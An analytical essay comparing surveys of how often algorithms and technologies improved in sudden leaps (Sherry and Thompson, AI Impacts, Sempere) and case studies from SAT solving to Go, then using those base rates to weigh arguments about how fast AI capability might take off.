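Famous fields such as SAT solving, chess and protein folding are a biased sample. A fairer sample has to include problems that few people find exciting. Sherry and Thompson collected 113 kinds of computing problem from textbooks, AI Impacts measured 38 trends in technology, and the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2020), in *Techprior database broad vs specific categories*, assessed 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. The yearly rates of sudden progress in these surveys differ by well over a factor of ten, mostly because the surveys count different things.

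### 113 families of algorithms

Sherry and Thompson drew their problems from university textbooks to avoid favouring problems with dramatic histories. They compared the courses at 20 leading computer science departments, picked 11 subjects that most of them covered, and took one widely used textbook per subject for each decade since the 1960s. This gave 57 textbooks, with gaps where newer subjects such as bioinformatics had no early ones. For each problem that a textbook author thought important, they grouped the algorithms that solve it into a "family". They left out problems that were only teaching exercises and traced later improvements through more than 1,137 research papers.

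An algorithm counts as an improvement only if it lowers the worst-case bound on the number of steps. One family of algorithms finds the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest total. Applied to a share's daily rises and falls, it finds the best period to have owned the share. The times below assume a list of a million numbers and a computer that performs a billion steps per second.

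| Year | Bound | Time | Gain over the previous method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | n³ | 32 years | – |
| By 1979 | n² | 17 minutes | 1,000,000× |
| By 1979 | n log n | 0.02 seconds | 50,000× |
| 1982 | n | 0.001 seconds | 20× |

The bound has not improved since 1982, and it can't, because a program has to read every number at least once.

The survey covers only exact algorithms, which guarantee the best answer. It leaves out approximate and quantum methods, and does not count improvements that come from using less memory or more processors. Most of the advances in chess, protein folding and language models therefore fall outside it. Judged by worst-case performance, Khachiyan's ellipsoid method would also count as an enormous leap and clause learning as no progress, since the worst case for SAT is still exponential.

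### Few improvements, some of them enormous

The families averaged only 1.44 improvements after their first algorithm, for a total of 163. Just under half had little or no speedup. Some of these already had the best possible algorithm, some had attracted little attention, and others remained too slow to be practical despite better bounds.

At the other extreme, 14% of families improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, typically because someone replaced an exponential algorithm with a polynomial one. About 31% of families began with an exponential algorithm, so perhaps half of those now have a faster kind. One example is the optimal binary search tree, which arranges items so that a program can find the most popular ones in the fewest steps. Thirty items allow about 4 quadrillion arrangements. In 1971 Knuth showed how to build the best arrangement from the best arrangements of smaller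 groups, which takes about n³ steps for n items, or 27,000 for thirty. Hu and Tucker reduced this to n log n in the same year.

The typical family lies between these extremes, and its gain depends on the size of the problem:

| Number of items | Median gain per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

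*Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft by Sherry and Thompson, puts the gain from hardware since 1978 at 50,000-fold, or just over 30% a year. The median algorithm family's gain overtakes hardware's only when the problem size reaches about a trillion items.

These yearly averages make progress look much smoother than it was. A gain of 15% a year compounds to about a thousandfold over 50 years, but a family with one or two improvements must have made nearly all of that gain in one or two steps. Sherry and Thompson contrast the smooth progress of hardware with the "large, but infrequent improvements" of algorithms.

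Sherry and Thompson also estimated how often an algorithm family moves from one class of bound to another. Between 1940 and 2019, a family with a bound of n³ had a 1.55% chance per year of moving to n², or about once in 65 years. A family at n² had a 0.5% chance per year of moving to n, or once in 200 years. Some of these moves are smaller than they look, because the estimates round intermediate bounds up to the next class. An improvement from n^2.1 to n², for example, counts as a move from n³ to n² but is only a fourfold gain at a million items.

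In the 1970s, researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families known by then, and the share fell in later decades. Researchers may have run out of easy improvements, reached theoretical limits, or moved on to approximate methods.

Many of the largest gains are less impressive than they look. The first algorithm in a family is often brute force, which tries every possibility, and researchers may replace it almost immediately. It took them at most two years to replace the n³ method for finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. As with KataGo, gains over a first attempt are weak evidence of how often leaps occur in a mature field.

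The results hardly depend on how one divides problems into families. The earlier draft by Sherry and Thompson had 128 families instead of 113, and found that 13% had been transformed, with the same median gains. Both versions use the same textbooks and papers, so the draft is not an independent check.

### Do hidden constants spoil the result?

Sherry and Thompson needed full step counts to check whether large constants often cancel the gains, as they do in matrix multiplication. Only 11% of the papers gave one, so the researchers worked out others from the pseudocode. Counting sort, for instance, has a bound of n, but it goes through the data four times, so they counted 4n steps.

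In the 65% of algorithm families where the first and last algorithms could be compared, including the constants hardly changed the total gain. In families that went from exponential to polynomial time, the constants shrank by 28% on average.

This is good evidence that constants don't usually cancel the gains. But the missing 35% may well include the worst cases, since complicated algorithms tend to have large constants and their steps are the hardest to count. Step counts also don't fully determine running time, because two programs with the same number of steps can run at very different speeds if one of them often waits for data from memory.

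### Smooth on the scale of years

Grace seems to disagree with this picture of rare, large steps. In her 2013 survey, she concluded that improvements "tend to be incremental" and form a fairly smooth curve on the scale of years. Gains varied a lot from year to year but were rarely zero.

Much of the difference comes from what the two surveys measured. Grace mostly tracked the performance of whole programs, which combine many ideas and are used on a mix of problems, so one better component may speed up only part of the work. Sherry and Thompson tracked a single bound, which can change only when somebody proves a better one.

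The surveys agree much more closely on total progress. Grace found that algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware. On a logarithmic scale, the median algorithm family in Sherry and Thompson's survey improved about half as much as hardware for problems with a million items and about 90% as much for problems with a billion.

Grace's conclusion about smoothness also depends on the period she studied. Her SAT competition data began after Chaff, and she finished before AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2. Her work did come late enough to include the first reactions to AlexNet. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the type of network it used, wrote in a 2013 email that computer vision researchers were "stunned". But he described the method as his own old one with a few tricks, and credited a very efficient program for graphics chips that let the team try many variations over eight months. Experts can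 therefore be astonished by a result that needed no big new idea and was only a few years ahead of the trend.

### 38 trends that people suspected of jumping

AI Impacts looked well beyond computing. Its researchers gathered suspected cases of sudden progress, partly by offering a bounty for suggestions, and found data on 38 related trends, from bridge spans to deaths from syphilis. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump worth ten years or more of earlier progress. Twelve (32%) had at least one that was worth over a century and clearly departed from the earlier trend. Ten events caused these largest jumps:

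| Event | Year | What jumped |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 2650 BC | Height of structures |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of short messages |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of short messages |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic |
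| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge spans |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Power of explosives for their weight |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of delivering weapons across the Atlantic |
| Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction |

Few of these jumps came mainly from one new idea. The jump in superconductors is probably the best candidate. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when very cold, and physicists thought that theory ruled them out above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 two researchers tried ceramics containing copper and oxygen instead of the usual alloys, and reached roughly that limit. A year later, a related ceramic worked above 90 kelvin, 140 years ahead of the trend. Nuclear weapons also relied on a new discovery, but turning it into a bomb cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The *Great Eastern*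 was simply a much bigger ship than anyone else had thought worth building. Whether insights cause more jumps than routine work does is one of the questions Grace lists for future research.

When every trend is given equal weight, the average rate of these largest jumps was about one per 1,000 years per trend. Pooling all the years instead gives a rate of about one per 5,000 years, because a few trends include thousands of early years with poor data.

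AI Impacts treats its results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are, because a random set of trends would presumably have fewer. But the researchers followed some trends for only part of their history, so they may also have missed jumps. In an article first published in 2018, AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. By 2020 it had found 63 events that caused jumps that large. Grace, who had taken the difficulty of finding examples as a sign that there were few, wrote that such jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

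Jumps were much more common in single features of a product, such as a ship's size, than in measures of how well it does its job. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more. The six trends in product performance averaged 0.3, and none of those jumps reached a century. People can push one feature to an extreme by sacrificing others. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles into the air, but the shell was small and the crew could barely aim the gun at anything smaller than a city. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words.

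Only two of the 38 trends, the chess ratings and ImageNet results discussed earlier, concern AI software. Neither contained a jump, but two trends are far too few to show that software improves unusually smoothly. If each had a 32% chance of containing a jump, there would be a 46% chance that neither did.

Grace also noticed that jumps often came with a lasting change of pace. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the new superconductors were discovered, for instance, the record temperature rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but the faster progress of language models after o1 fits the pattern.

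### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

Sempere wanted a sample that hadn't been chosen for its jumps, so he used Wikipedia's list of technology histories. It includes roller coasters, condoms and portable gas stoves as well as aviation and nuclear power. He read about each technology, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its history included a jump. He thought that 19 did, 13 might, and 18 probably didn't. Twelve technologies, or 24% of the list, seemed to have had big jumps, including printing, aluminium production, radar and radio.

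This method can include jumps that nobody has measured, but it relies heavily on the impressions of one person, Sempere, who suspected that his interest in jumps led him to see too many.

Sempere also estimated a yearly rate of big jumps. Among the technologies that had one, excluding printing, the jump came an average of 88 years after 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. That suggests a rate of about 1% a year, ten times AI Impacts' figure, but it leaves out the 38 technologies that had no big jump. If each of those has existed for 150 to 250 years since 1750, including them lowers the rate to between 0.1% and 0.2%. Sempere's own estimate for all technologies, counting only jumps that would meet AI Impacts' strictest standard, is also about 0.1%.

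A researcher at AI Impacts pointed out that the 24% and the 32% describe different stages of the same selection. Sempere's 24% is an estimate of how many ordinary technologies look like strong candidates for a jump, and AI Impacts' 32% is an estimate of how many strong candidates turn out to have a very large and clear one. Multiplying the two gives about 8%. AI Impacts had also confirmed large and clear jumps in three of seven technologies that Sempere thought had plausibly seen a big jump. Using that fraction in place of the 32% gives about 10%. Seven cases are too few for a precise estimate, but roughly one technology in ten is more believable than either of the original numbers.

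The same researcher wondered whether broad categories had inflated Sempere's count. "Robotics" covers many technologies, so it has more chances to include a jump than "condoms", which covers only one. Sempere found big jumps in 5 of 21 broad categories and 7 of 29 narrow ones, or 24% of each, but the broad categories had more medium-sized jumps.

Sempere guessed a 30% chance of a large, clear jump in AI at some point, well above his figure for technologies in general. He based this on judgement and said he hadn't derived it in a principled way.

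### What counts as one event

| Source | What it followed | What counts as an event | Share with at least one | Events per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sherry and Thompson | 113 algorithm families | A better worst-case bound, however small the gain | Just over half, if the gain is noticeable | About 3% |
| AI Impacts | 38 trends | A clear jump of over a century | 32% | 0.1% |
| Sempere | 50 technologies | A jump that looks big to one reader | 24% | 0.1% to 0.2% |

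The 3% assumes that the average family has about 50 years of history. It is so much higher partly because it includes improvements of any size. Going from n^2.9 to n^2.8 counts the same as going from n² to n log n, although at a million items the first is a fourfold gain and the second is 50,000-fold.

None of these rates measures how often a single idea produced a leap. The improvements Sherry and Thompson counted usually have one clear idea behind them, but many may never have sped up a program that people used. The jumps AI Impacts found happened in practice, but most had causes other than a new idea.

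The methods also treat short histories differently. AI Impacts' method needs at least two earlier points to establish a trend, so only the third or a later record in an algorithm family could count as a jump. The average family has only 2.44 records, including its first algorithm. The method would therefore miss many of the largest improvements in computing, even if they had worked perfectly in practice.

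Surveys also disagree about whether the first appearance of an invention counts as a jump. Sempere counts the invention of the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA, as a big jump in itself. AI Impacts excludes such cases, arguing that an important invention should also cause a jump in some broader measure that people were already improving. The choice can also change the date of a jump. Sempere credits the Wright brothers with a jump in aviation, but their first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour. Grace calculates that even if it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend set by ships. The jump she counts came 16 years later.

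People who agree that a technology jumped may disagree about the size of the jump. The 400-year figure for the *Great Eastern* comes from comparing its tonnage with that of warships. *Discontinuous Progress*, Sempere's separate investigation, compares its length with that of passenger ships and puts it only about 40 years ahead. Sempere also lists the transistor as a possible big jump because a 1959 design later made modern chips possible, but critics point out that the computation a dollar could buy kept growing at almost the same rate.

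Other critics doubt that such counts are useful. They argue that, with enough hindsight, someone can find a smooth curve behind almost any upheaval, and that it would be more informative to ask whether the change was sudden for the people it affected. Steady progress in European shipbuilding, for example, would have looked sudden to the Aztecs. Sempere replied that he had not gone looking for smooth curves. He counted radar as a jump, even though it improved through several versions during the Second World War, because it advanced so quickly that German submarines became much less effective.

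## How often the leaps occurred across the cases

None of the six fields outside language modelling had a clear single-insight leap, and four of them had one bundled leap each. The table lists the main candidates. "Years" means years ahead of the earlier trend.

| Field | Candidate | Year | Size of gain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Clause learning, completed by Chaff | 2001 | At least 15× | Bundled leap |
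| SAT | MiniSat | 2003 | 18× on one problem, a loss on another | Gradual |
| SAT | AI-written solver | 2025 | 4% more problems solved | Gradual |
| Linear programming | Ellipsoid method | 1979 | None in practice | Theory-only leap |
| Linear programming | Interior-point methods | 1984 | Competitive after seven years | Gradual |
| Integer programming | Mature dual simplex method | 1994 | 5.5× | Gradual |
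| Integer programming | Backlog of old ideas in CPLEX 6.5 | 1998 | Just over 10× | Bundled leap (borderline) |
| Linear programming | Strongly polynomial algorithm | 2026 | None yet | Theory-only leap |
| Factoring | Quadratic sieve | 1981 | Twice as many digits in a decade | Gradual |
| Factoring | Number field sieve | 1988 | None at first, later enormous | Gradual |
| Factoring | Shor's algorithm | 1994 | None yet | Theory-only leap |
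| Factoring | Two new proven bounds | 2026 | None in practice | Theory-only leaps |
| Factoring | Records on graphics processors | 2026 | 5 years | Gradual |
| Protein structure | AlphaFold | 2018 | 17 years | Gradual (borderline) |
| Protein structure | AlphaFold 2 | 2020 | 14 years | Bundled leap |
| Chess | Rybka 3 | 2008 | 3 years | Gradual |
| Chess | AlphaZero | 2017 | 1 to 2 years | Gradual |
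| Chess | Stockfish's neural network | 2020 | About 1 year | Gradual |
| Go | Monte Carlo tree search | 2006 | Ten ranks in nine years | Gradual |
| Go | AlphaGo | 2015–17 | 5 years, then 8.5 to 11 | Bundled leap (borderline) |
| *Not counted* | | | | |
| Discrete logarithms | Joux and others | 2013 | 45 to 170 years | Bundled leap |
| Go (training cost) | KataGo | 2019 | 50× | Bundled leap (weak) |
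| Language models | Transformer | 2017 | Roughly 77× | Gradual (borderline) |
| Language models | Reasoning training | 2024 | 10×, or 2 years | Gradual |

AI systems produced three of the five theory-only leaps, all in October and November 2026.

### The strict and loose counts

A field-year is one year of one field's recorded history. SAT solving has 34, counting from the first competition in 1992. Linear and integer programming together have 79 (from 1947), factoring has 56 (from 1970), protein structure prediction has 32 (from 1994), and chess and Go have 42 each (from 1984).

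34 + 79 + 56 + 32 + 42 + 42 = 285 field-years

The strict count includes only single-insight leaps, and the loose count adds bundled ones:

- strict: 0 ÷ 285 = 0
- loose: 4 ÷ 285 = 1.4% a year, or one leap per 71 field-years

With so few events, luck could have changed the count a lot. If leaps happen independently at a constant average rate, their count follows a Poisson distribution. An expected count of 9.15 leaps in 285 field-years would then give only a 5% chance of seeing four or fewer, and an expected count of 1.37 would give only a 5% chance of seeing four or more. Dividing both expected counts by 285 gives a 90% interval of 0.5% to 3.2% a year.

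For the strict count, the lower end of the range is zero. If the expected number of leaps were 3.00, the chance of seeing none would be e⁻³, or 5%, so the upper end is 3.00 ÷ 285, or 1.1% a year. Seeing none is therefore consistent with a field having a single-insight leap about once a century.

The uncertainty is larger than these intervals suggest. DeepMind made both AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 with deep learning, so the two leaps are hardly independent. The intervals also don't account for doubts about the verdicts. Clause learning, AlphaGo, the first AlphaFold, and the number field sieve on numbers of special form could reasonably count as single-insight leaps. The quadratic sieve might also qualify if someone tested it against its predecessor on an old computer. With all five included, the strict rate would be 1.8% a year (0.7% to 3.7%).

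The strict count may also be low because one idea rarely accounts for most of a gain in a mature program. Koch and colleagues explain that the parts of an integer programming solver often help each other, as when one simplification removes variables and lets another remove more. But when someone switches a part off, the others often make up for some of the loss. Both effects make it hard to credit a gain to one part.

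I leave out discrete logarithms because they are a separate problem that draws attention here mainly because it had a leap. I also leave out KataGo because it reduced the computation needed for training rather than improving the best play. Counting several measures per field would give each field more chances to show a leap.

The count also omits language model training, because that is the field people want to forecast and because judging which of its advances were leaps depends on uncertain extrapolation. For small models, trained with 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues think all algorithmic progress could amount to only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they expect from ten years of better hardware. If the count included the field from 2012 and treated the transformer as a single-insight leap, the strict rate would be 1 ÷ 299, or 0.3% a year, and the loose rate would be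 1.7% a year.

### Changing the assumptions

| Change | Strict count | Loose count | Field-years | Loose rate per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 285 | 1.4% | 0.5% to 3.2% |
| Threshold of 5 years or 5× | 2 | 6 | 285 | 2.1% | 0.9% to 4.2% |
| Threshold of 20 years or 20× | 0 | 0 | 285 | 0 | 0 to 1.1% |
| Without the two borderline leaps | 0 | 2 | 285 | 0.7% | 0.1% to 2.2% |
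| With discrete logarithms and KataGo | 0 | 6 | 285 | 2.1% | 0.9% to 4.2% |
| Any one field dropped | 0 | 3 or 4 | 206 to 253 | 1.2% to 1.7% | 0.3% to 4.0% at the widest |
| No field starts before 1990 | 0 | 4 | 210 | 1.9% | 0.7% to 4.4% |
| SAT from 1962, chess from 1960 | 0 | 4 | 339 | 1.2% | 0.4% to 2.7% |

The choice of threshold affects the count most. Halving it adds MiniSat and the dual simplex method. It also makes AlphaGo a single-insight leap, because the 2015 version was about five years ahead and its policy network accounted for most of the gain. The dual simplex method is the other single-insight leap, if an idea from 1954 can count as new. Doubling the threshold removes all four leaps, although Chaff might still qualify because its 15-fold gain is a minimum. Most of the leaps in these fields were therefore modest.

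The measured size of a gain depends on the time limit for each problem. Koch and colleagues found that new integer programming solvers were 37 times as fast as old ones with a limit of one hour, and 335 times as fast with a limit of 24 hours, because each failure by an old solver then counted as 24 hours. CPLEX 6.5 only just passed the tenfold test with a limit of about eight hours, so it might have failed with a shorter one.

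Start dates and the choice of fields make less difference. All four leaps came between 1998 and 2020, and the 93 field-years before 1994 had none. If leaps occurred at a constant rate, the chance of all four falling in the later 192 field-years would be (192 ÷ 285)⁴, or 21%, so the lack of early leaps is little evidence that they have become more common. The early years also have the poorest measurements.

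### Famous fields and broader surveys

People know about these fields largely because they progressed, so the rate for an ordinary field is probably lower than 1.4%. Protein structure prediction, for instance, would probably not be on the list without AlphaFold 2. Sherry and Thompson warn that a few case studies are unlikely to represent algorithms in general, and criticise the 2010 report by President Obama's science advisers for generalising from linear solvers alone.

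Using a list made before the leaps happened reduces this bias. Grace chose SAT solving, chess, Go, factoring and integer programming for her 2013 survey. In the 65 field-years since then, those five fields have had one leap, AlphaGo, which gives a rate of 1.5% a year. That is close to the main estimate, but because it is based on a single leap, the 90% interval is wide, from 0.1% to 7.3%.

The broader surveys mostly suggest lower rates. AI Impacts found a rate of about 0.1% a year for clear jumps of at least a century. At that rate, 285 field-years would produce about 0.3 such jumps on average, so finding none in the six fields is unsurprising. AI Impacts counted 14 of these clear jumps, and 88 jumps of at least ten years, clear or not. Scaling the 0.1% by the ratio of these counts gives about 0.6% a year for ten-year jumps, which is less than half the loose rate but just inside its interval.

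Even in the trends that AI Impacts examined because people suspected a jump, the largest clear jumps made up only 14% of total progress on average. Sherry and Thompson's rate of about 3% a year is higher than the loose rate, but it includes every better bound.

### Why theory looks jumpy and benchmarks look smooth

*A Tale of Two Sieves* recounts a 1970s estimate that a 129-digit RSA number would be safe for 40 quadrillion years. The quadratic sieve factored it in 1994. Yet the record for the largest number factored rose fairly steadily over that period. Other fields show much the same contrast between a badly wrong forecast and steady progress.

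Benchmarks that average over many problems can hide leaps on a few of them. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, and a new idea lets five of them be solved a thousand times faster but doesn't affect the rest. The geometric mean speedup is 1,000^(5/100), or about 1.41. Anyone who needs to solve those five problems gets a thousandfold speedup, but the benchmark improves by only 41%. If a similar idea for five other problems arrives every year, the benchmark shows smooth growth of 41% a year.

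Integer programming works somewhat like this. Koch and colleagues say that a typical problem goes from unsolvable to solved, almost always because of a better algorithm, and is then solved steadily faster until it is easy. They cite an earlier study in which CPLEX became 12 times as fast on average between 1997 and 2002, but 528 times as fast on problems that had taken over 27 hours. They also find that each new idea helps a smaller share of problems than the last. A proven bound, by contrast, describes only the worst case, so one proof can change it completely.

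Many gains also grow with the size of the problem. The number field sieve had little or no advantage for numbers small enough to factor in 1990, so its benefit arrived gradually as people factored larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some ideas in AI might even make small models worse and large ones better. Researchers who tested such an idea only on small models would probably drop it.

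Other ideas become useful only once the hardware exists or someone builds them into a usable program. Shor's algorithm still needs a large quantum computer, and cutting planes reached commercial solvers about forty years after Gomory began work on them. Such an idea may then be introduced alongside many others, as cutting planes were in CPLEX 6.5, or its benefit may be spread over several releases.

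New methods also tend to start out weak, as Grasp and the first commercial system based on Karmarkar's method did, while old ones have had decades of refinement. A new method may therefore be only slightly better than the old one when it first overtakes it, even if it eventually becomes much better.

Steady improvement in computers makes progress look smoother in any record that doesn't hold hardware fixed. Thompson and colleagues found that computing power explained 49% to 94% of the improvement in five areas, including weather prediction and oil exploration, though these figures include some of the effect of better software.

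### What the leaps have in common

Neglect seems to have made leaps easier in Go, protein structure prediction and integer programming, because a well-organised team could make several years of overdue progress at once. SAT solving fits this explanation less well, because researchers were already competing to write better solvers in 1992.

New resources were important for AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2, which a rich company backed, but they don't explain Chaff, and the discrete logarithm record of 2013 used far less computing power than the previous record. More of the leaps involved a new kind of method, though CPLEX 6.5 relied on old ones.

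These features also appear in cases without a leap. Karmarkar's method was new and had AT&T's funding, and Monte Carlo tree search was a new kind of method in a neglected field, yet both brought gradual progress.

Four leaps are too few to establish a pattern. If half of all candidate ideas have some feature unrelated to leaps, the chance that all four leaps share it is 1 in 16. Someone who checked ten such features, each independent of the others, would have a 48% chance of finding at least one that all four leaps shared.

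## What the rates imply for takeoff speed

At 1.4% a year, a field has about a 7% chance of a leap in any five years. On that basis, a single idea is unlikely to take AI abruptly past human ability. People who expect such a jump mostly don't dispute the history, but argue that intelligence is unlike SAT solving or factoring, or that AI will change the rate by doing its own research.

### A few deep insights or many small ones

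The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued since a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson that intelligence depends on a small number of deep insights. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) cites human evolution as evidence. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet people have walked on the Moon. If modest changes to the brain led to such large gains in ability, programmers might get similar gains from modest changes to an AI.

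AI Impacts replies that evolution selected for survival and social success, not science or engineering, and that it is unclear whether humans were so far ahead of other apes at surviving and succeeding socially. If evolution had selected for engineering, somewhat worse engineers with chimpanzee-sized brains might have appeared before humans. Because language lets people pool their discoveries, much of the gap between humans and other apes may also be between groups rather than individual brains.

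Hanson thinks intelligence consists of many separate tools and a lot of knowledge, so any one insight helps with only a few tasks. He compares it to what makes a city work well. A good city depends on thousands of small things, so nobody expects a mayor to discover the secret of cities and overtake the rest of the world. The success of language models is partly evidence against his view, since models with one basic design learned to translate, program and prove theorems. But they needed an enormous amount of human knowledge to do so, as he would have expected.

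Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argues on economic grounds that before anyone builds an AI that can do something extremely valuable, someone will probably build one that does it slightly worse. The weaker version will already be worth a lot, so investors will pay many people to improve it, leaving little room for a sudden jump. Christiano calls takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, several times the present rate.

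In a series of exchanges with Christiano in 2021, Yudkowsky answered that some successful projects start from an idea that nearly everyone else thinks is wrong, so investors may ignore the weaker versions that come first. He argued that regulation could also keep early AI from affecting the economy much. He added that although a language model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows, nobody could predict from the curve when it would gain a new ability. Christiano accepted that progress can jump in small fields but expected it to become smoother as more money came in.

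Go, protein structure prediction and integer programming fit Christiano's view fairly well, because each had neglected opportunities before its leap. If anything, language modelling now gets too much investment, with far more money than any of those fields had.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also looked for something to bet on, and chose whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least a 16% chance and Christiano less than 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Since Yudkowsky had thought this about twice as likely, the result is weak evidence for his view, favouring it by a factor of about two. It shows that progress was faster than Christiano expected, but is little evidence of whether one insight caused it.

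### Thresholds, copies and uneven skills

AI Impacts reviewed several other reasons to expect a jump near human-level AI and found none of them convincing, though it considers the question open.

One argument for a fast takeoff is that a company with a single human-level AI could immediately run thousands of copies. The same is true of any software. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers overnight, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse. Copying therefore makes a jump in performance more important, but doesn't cause one.

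Steady technical progress may also make a technology suddenly more useful by crossing a threshold, as when boats become good enough to reach the next island. AI Impacts responds with the example of an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the better gun would also be much more expensive. Value for money would therefore hardly jump, although bullet speed might. This reply works only if manufacturers know where the threshold is, and nobody knows that for AI.

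The argument from uneven skills is harder to dismiss. By the time a self-driving car is safe enough to go everywhere, it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. People can usually use a machine's strengths before it replaces them, as drivers already do with navigation. But AI Impacts concedes that a driver can't use a computer's speed in this way. The same could apply to research. An AI that works a hundred times faster than a person gains little from its speed while it has to wait for a person's approval at every step.

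AI Impacts also wrote that it would think a jump somewhat more likely if recent AI progress included a substantial discontinuity in something people had been trying to improve. AlphaFold 2 meets that condition because it was about 14 years ahead of its trend.

### A simple core that nobody has found

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, defends a version of the "one algorithm" argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks human intelligence has a fairly simple core, which language models lack. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, looks much the same throughout, and people invented algebra and spacecraft with the same brains that had evolved for life in the wild. He concludes that there must be some general way of learning that works for all of these. Byrnes guesses that once researchers find it and it does anything impressive, superhuman AI might be only 0 to 30 person-years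 of work away.

Byrnes also replies to Christiano that weaker versions of the new method will come first, but hardly anyone will care because language models will outperform them.

The number field sieve shows how this could happen. Its advantage appeared gradually because it was invented when computers were too slow to benefit from it. If nobody had thought of it until 2020, when the factoring record reached 250 digits, it would have been an obvious leap from a single insight, cutting the work about 270-fold at once by the usual formula. If a much better learning method exists and also needs a lot of computation, it could have a similar effect, because the data centres to run it have already been built.

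The weak point in Byrnes's argument is the claim that language models lack the core. They have since solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, such as finding a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. That doesn't prove they learn as people do, but it leaves fewer limitations for a missing core to explain. A jump would also be smaller in practice, since a new method would have to overtake much stronger AI than existed when Byrnes wrote.

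### Choosing the reference class

Yudkowsky would say that SAT solving and factoring are the wrong cases to use. Each of those programs works on one narrow problem, and for most of their history none of them helped write its successor. In *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), he argued that base rates work well for predicting things like how late students finish their essays, where new cases closely resemble old ones. For something unprecedented, each side can pick a reference class that gives the answer it wants, and the debate makes no further progress.

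In their debate later that year, Hanson argued that it is far too easy to invent theories about the future. He preferred theories that people had already tested on familiar cases. Without a constraint like this, a forecaster can tell a plausible story for a takeoff of one day or one century, and nothing in either story will show which is wrong.

Both have a point, so it helps to check how much the answer changes with a reference class more like AI. Chess, Go, protein structure prediction and language modelling since 2012, when deep learning took off, give 56 field-years and two leaps, AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2. That is a rate of 3.6% a year (90% interval 0.6% to 11%), two and a half times the rate for all six fields. It is probably too high, because deep learning is famous partly for these two successes. Still, even 3.6% means an average of one leap per field every 28 years. Someone who expects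 a leap in AI within a few years needs a reason other than these base rates.

### How much a tenfold idea is worth

The same idea counts for less in a faster field. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a tenfold idea is worth

ln 10 ÷ ln 3 = 2.1 years

and a ten-year leap would have to improve efficiency by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000-fold. The table compares this with slower fields.

| Yearly improvement | What a tenfold idea is worth | Gain needed for a ten-year leap |
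|---|---|---|
| 19% (SAT solvers, 2007–2011) | 13 years | 6× |
| 23% (integer programming, 2001–2020) | 11 years | 8× |
| 3× (roughly, language models) | 2.1 years | 59,000× |
| 10× (Epoch AI's broader estimate) | 1 year | 10 billion× |

The absence of ten-year leaps in language modelling is weak evidence that big ideas are rare there. A single idea that gave a tenfold improvement would have been historic in SAT solving, but in language modelling it would look like a couple of years of good progress.

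Such an idea could still do harm. A company that found it could train a model as if it had ten times as many chips. If the idea also made models cheaper to run, the company could run ten times as many copies. If the computation used for training also quadruples each year, algorithms and computation together improve twelvefold a year, and the idea would put the company about 11 months ahead of the trend. That is a long time if its rivals are only a few months behind. If AI research sped up further, the same idea would put the company ahead by less time, but its immediate effect would be just as large.

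### If research itself speeds up

Suppose leaps arrive at a rate of r per year and research runs a times as fast as it used to. The chance of at least one leap in T years is then

1 − exp(−r × a × T)

For the loose rate of 1.4%, tenfold research and five years, r × a × T is 0.7, and the chance is 1 − e^(−0.7), or 50%. Here are the chances over five years for several rates:

| Rate per year | Normal speed | 10 times as fast | 30 times as fast |
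|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (AI Impacts, clear jumps of a century) | 0.5% | 5% | 14% |
| 0.5% (low end of the loose rate) | 2% | 22% | 53% |
| 1.1% (highest plausible strict rate) | 5% | 42% | 81% |
| 1.4% (loose rate) | 7% | 50% | 88% |
| 3.2% (high end of the loose rate) | 15% | 80% | 99% |
| 3.6% (fields using deep learning) | 16% | 83% | Over 99% |

The strict count includes no leaps. A rate of zero would make the chance of a leap zero at any speed, so the table uses the top of the strict count's range.

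The formula assumes that leaps are independent, that research speeds up at once and stays fast, and that ten times as much research finds ten times as many leaps. The last assumption is probably too generous. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom found that keeping up the growth in the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If the rate of leaps grew only with the square root of research speed, the 50% in the table would fall to 20% and the 88% to 32%.

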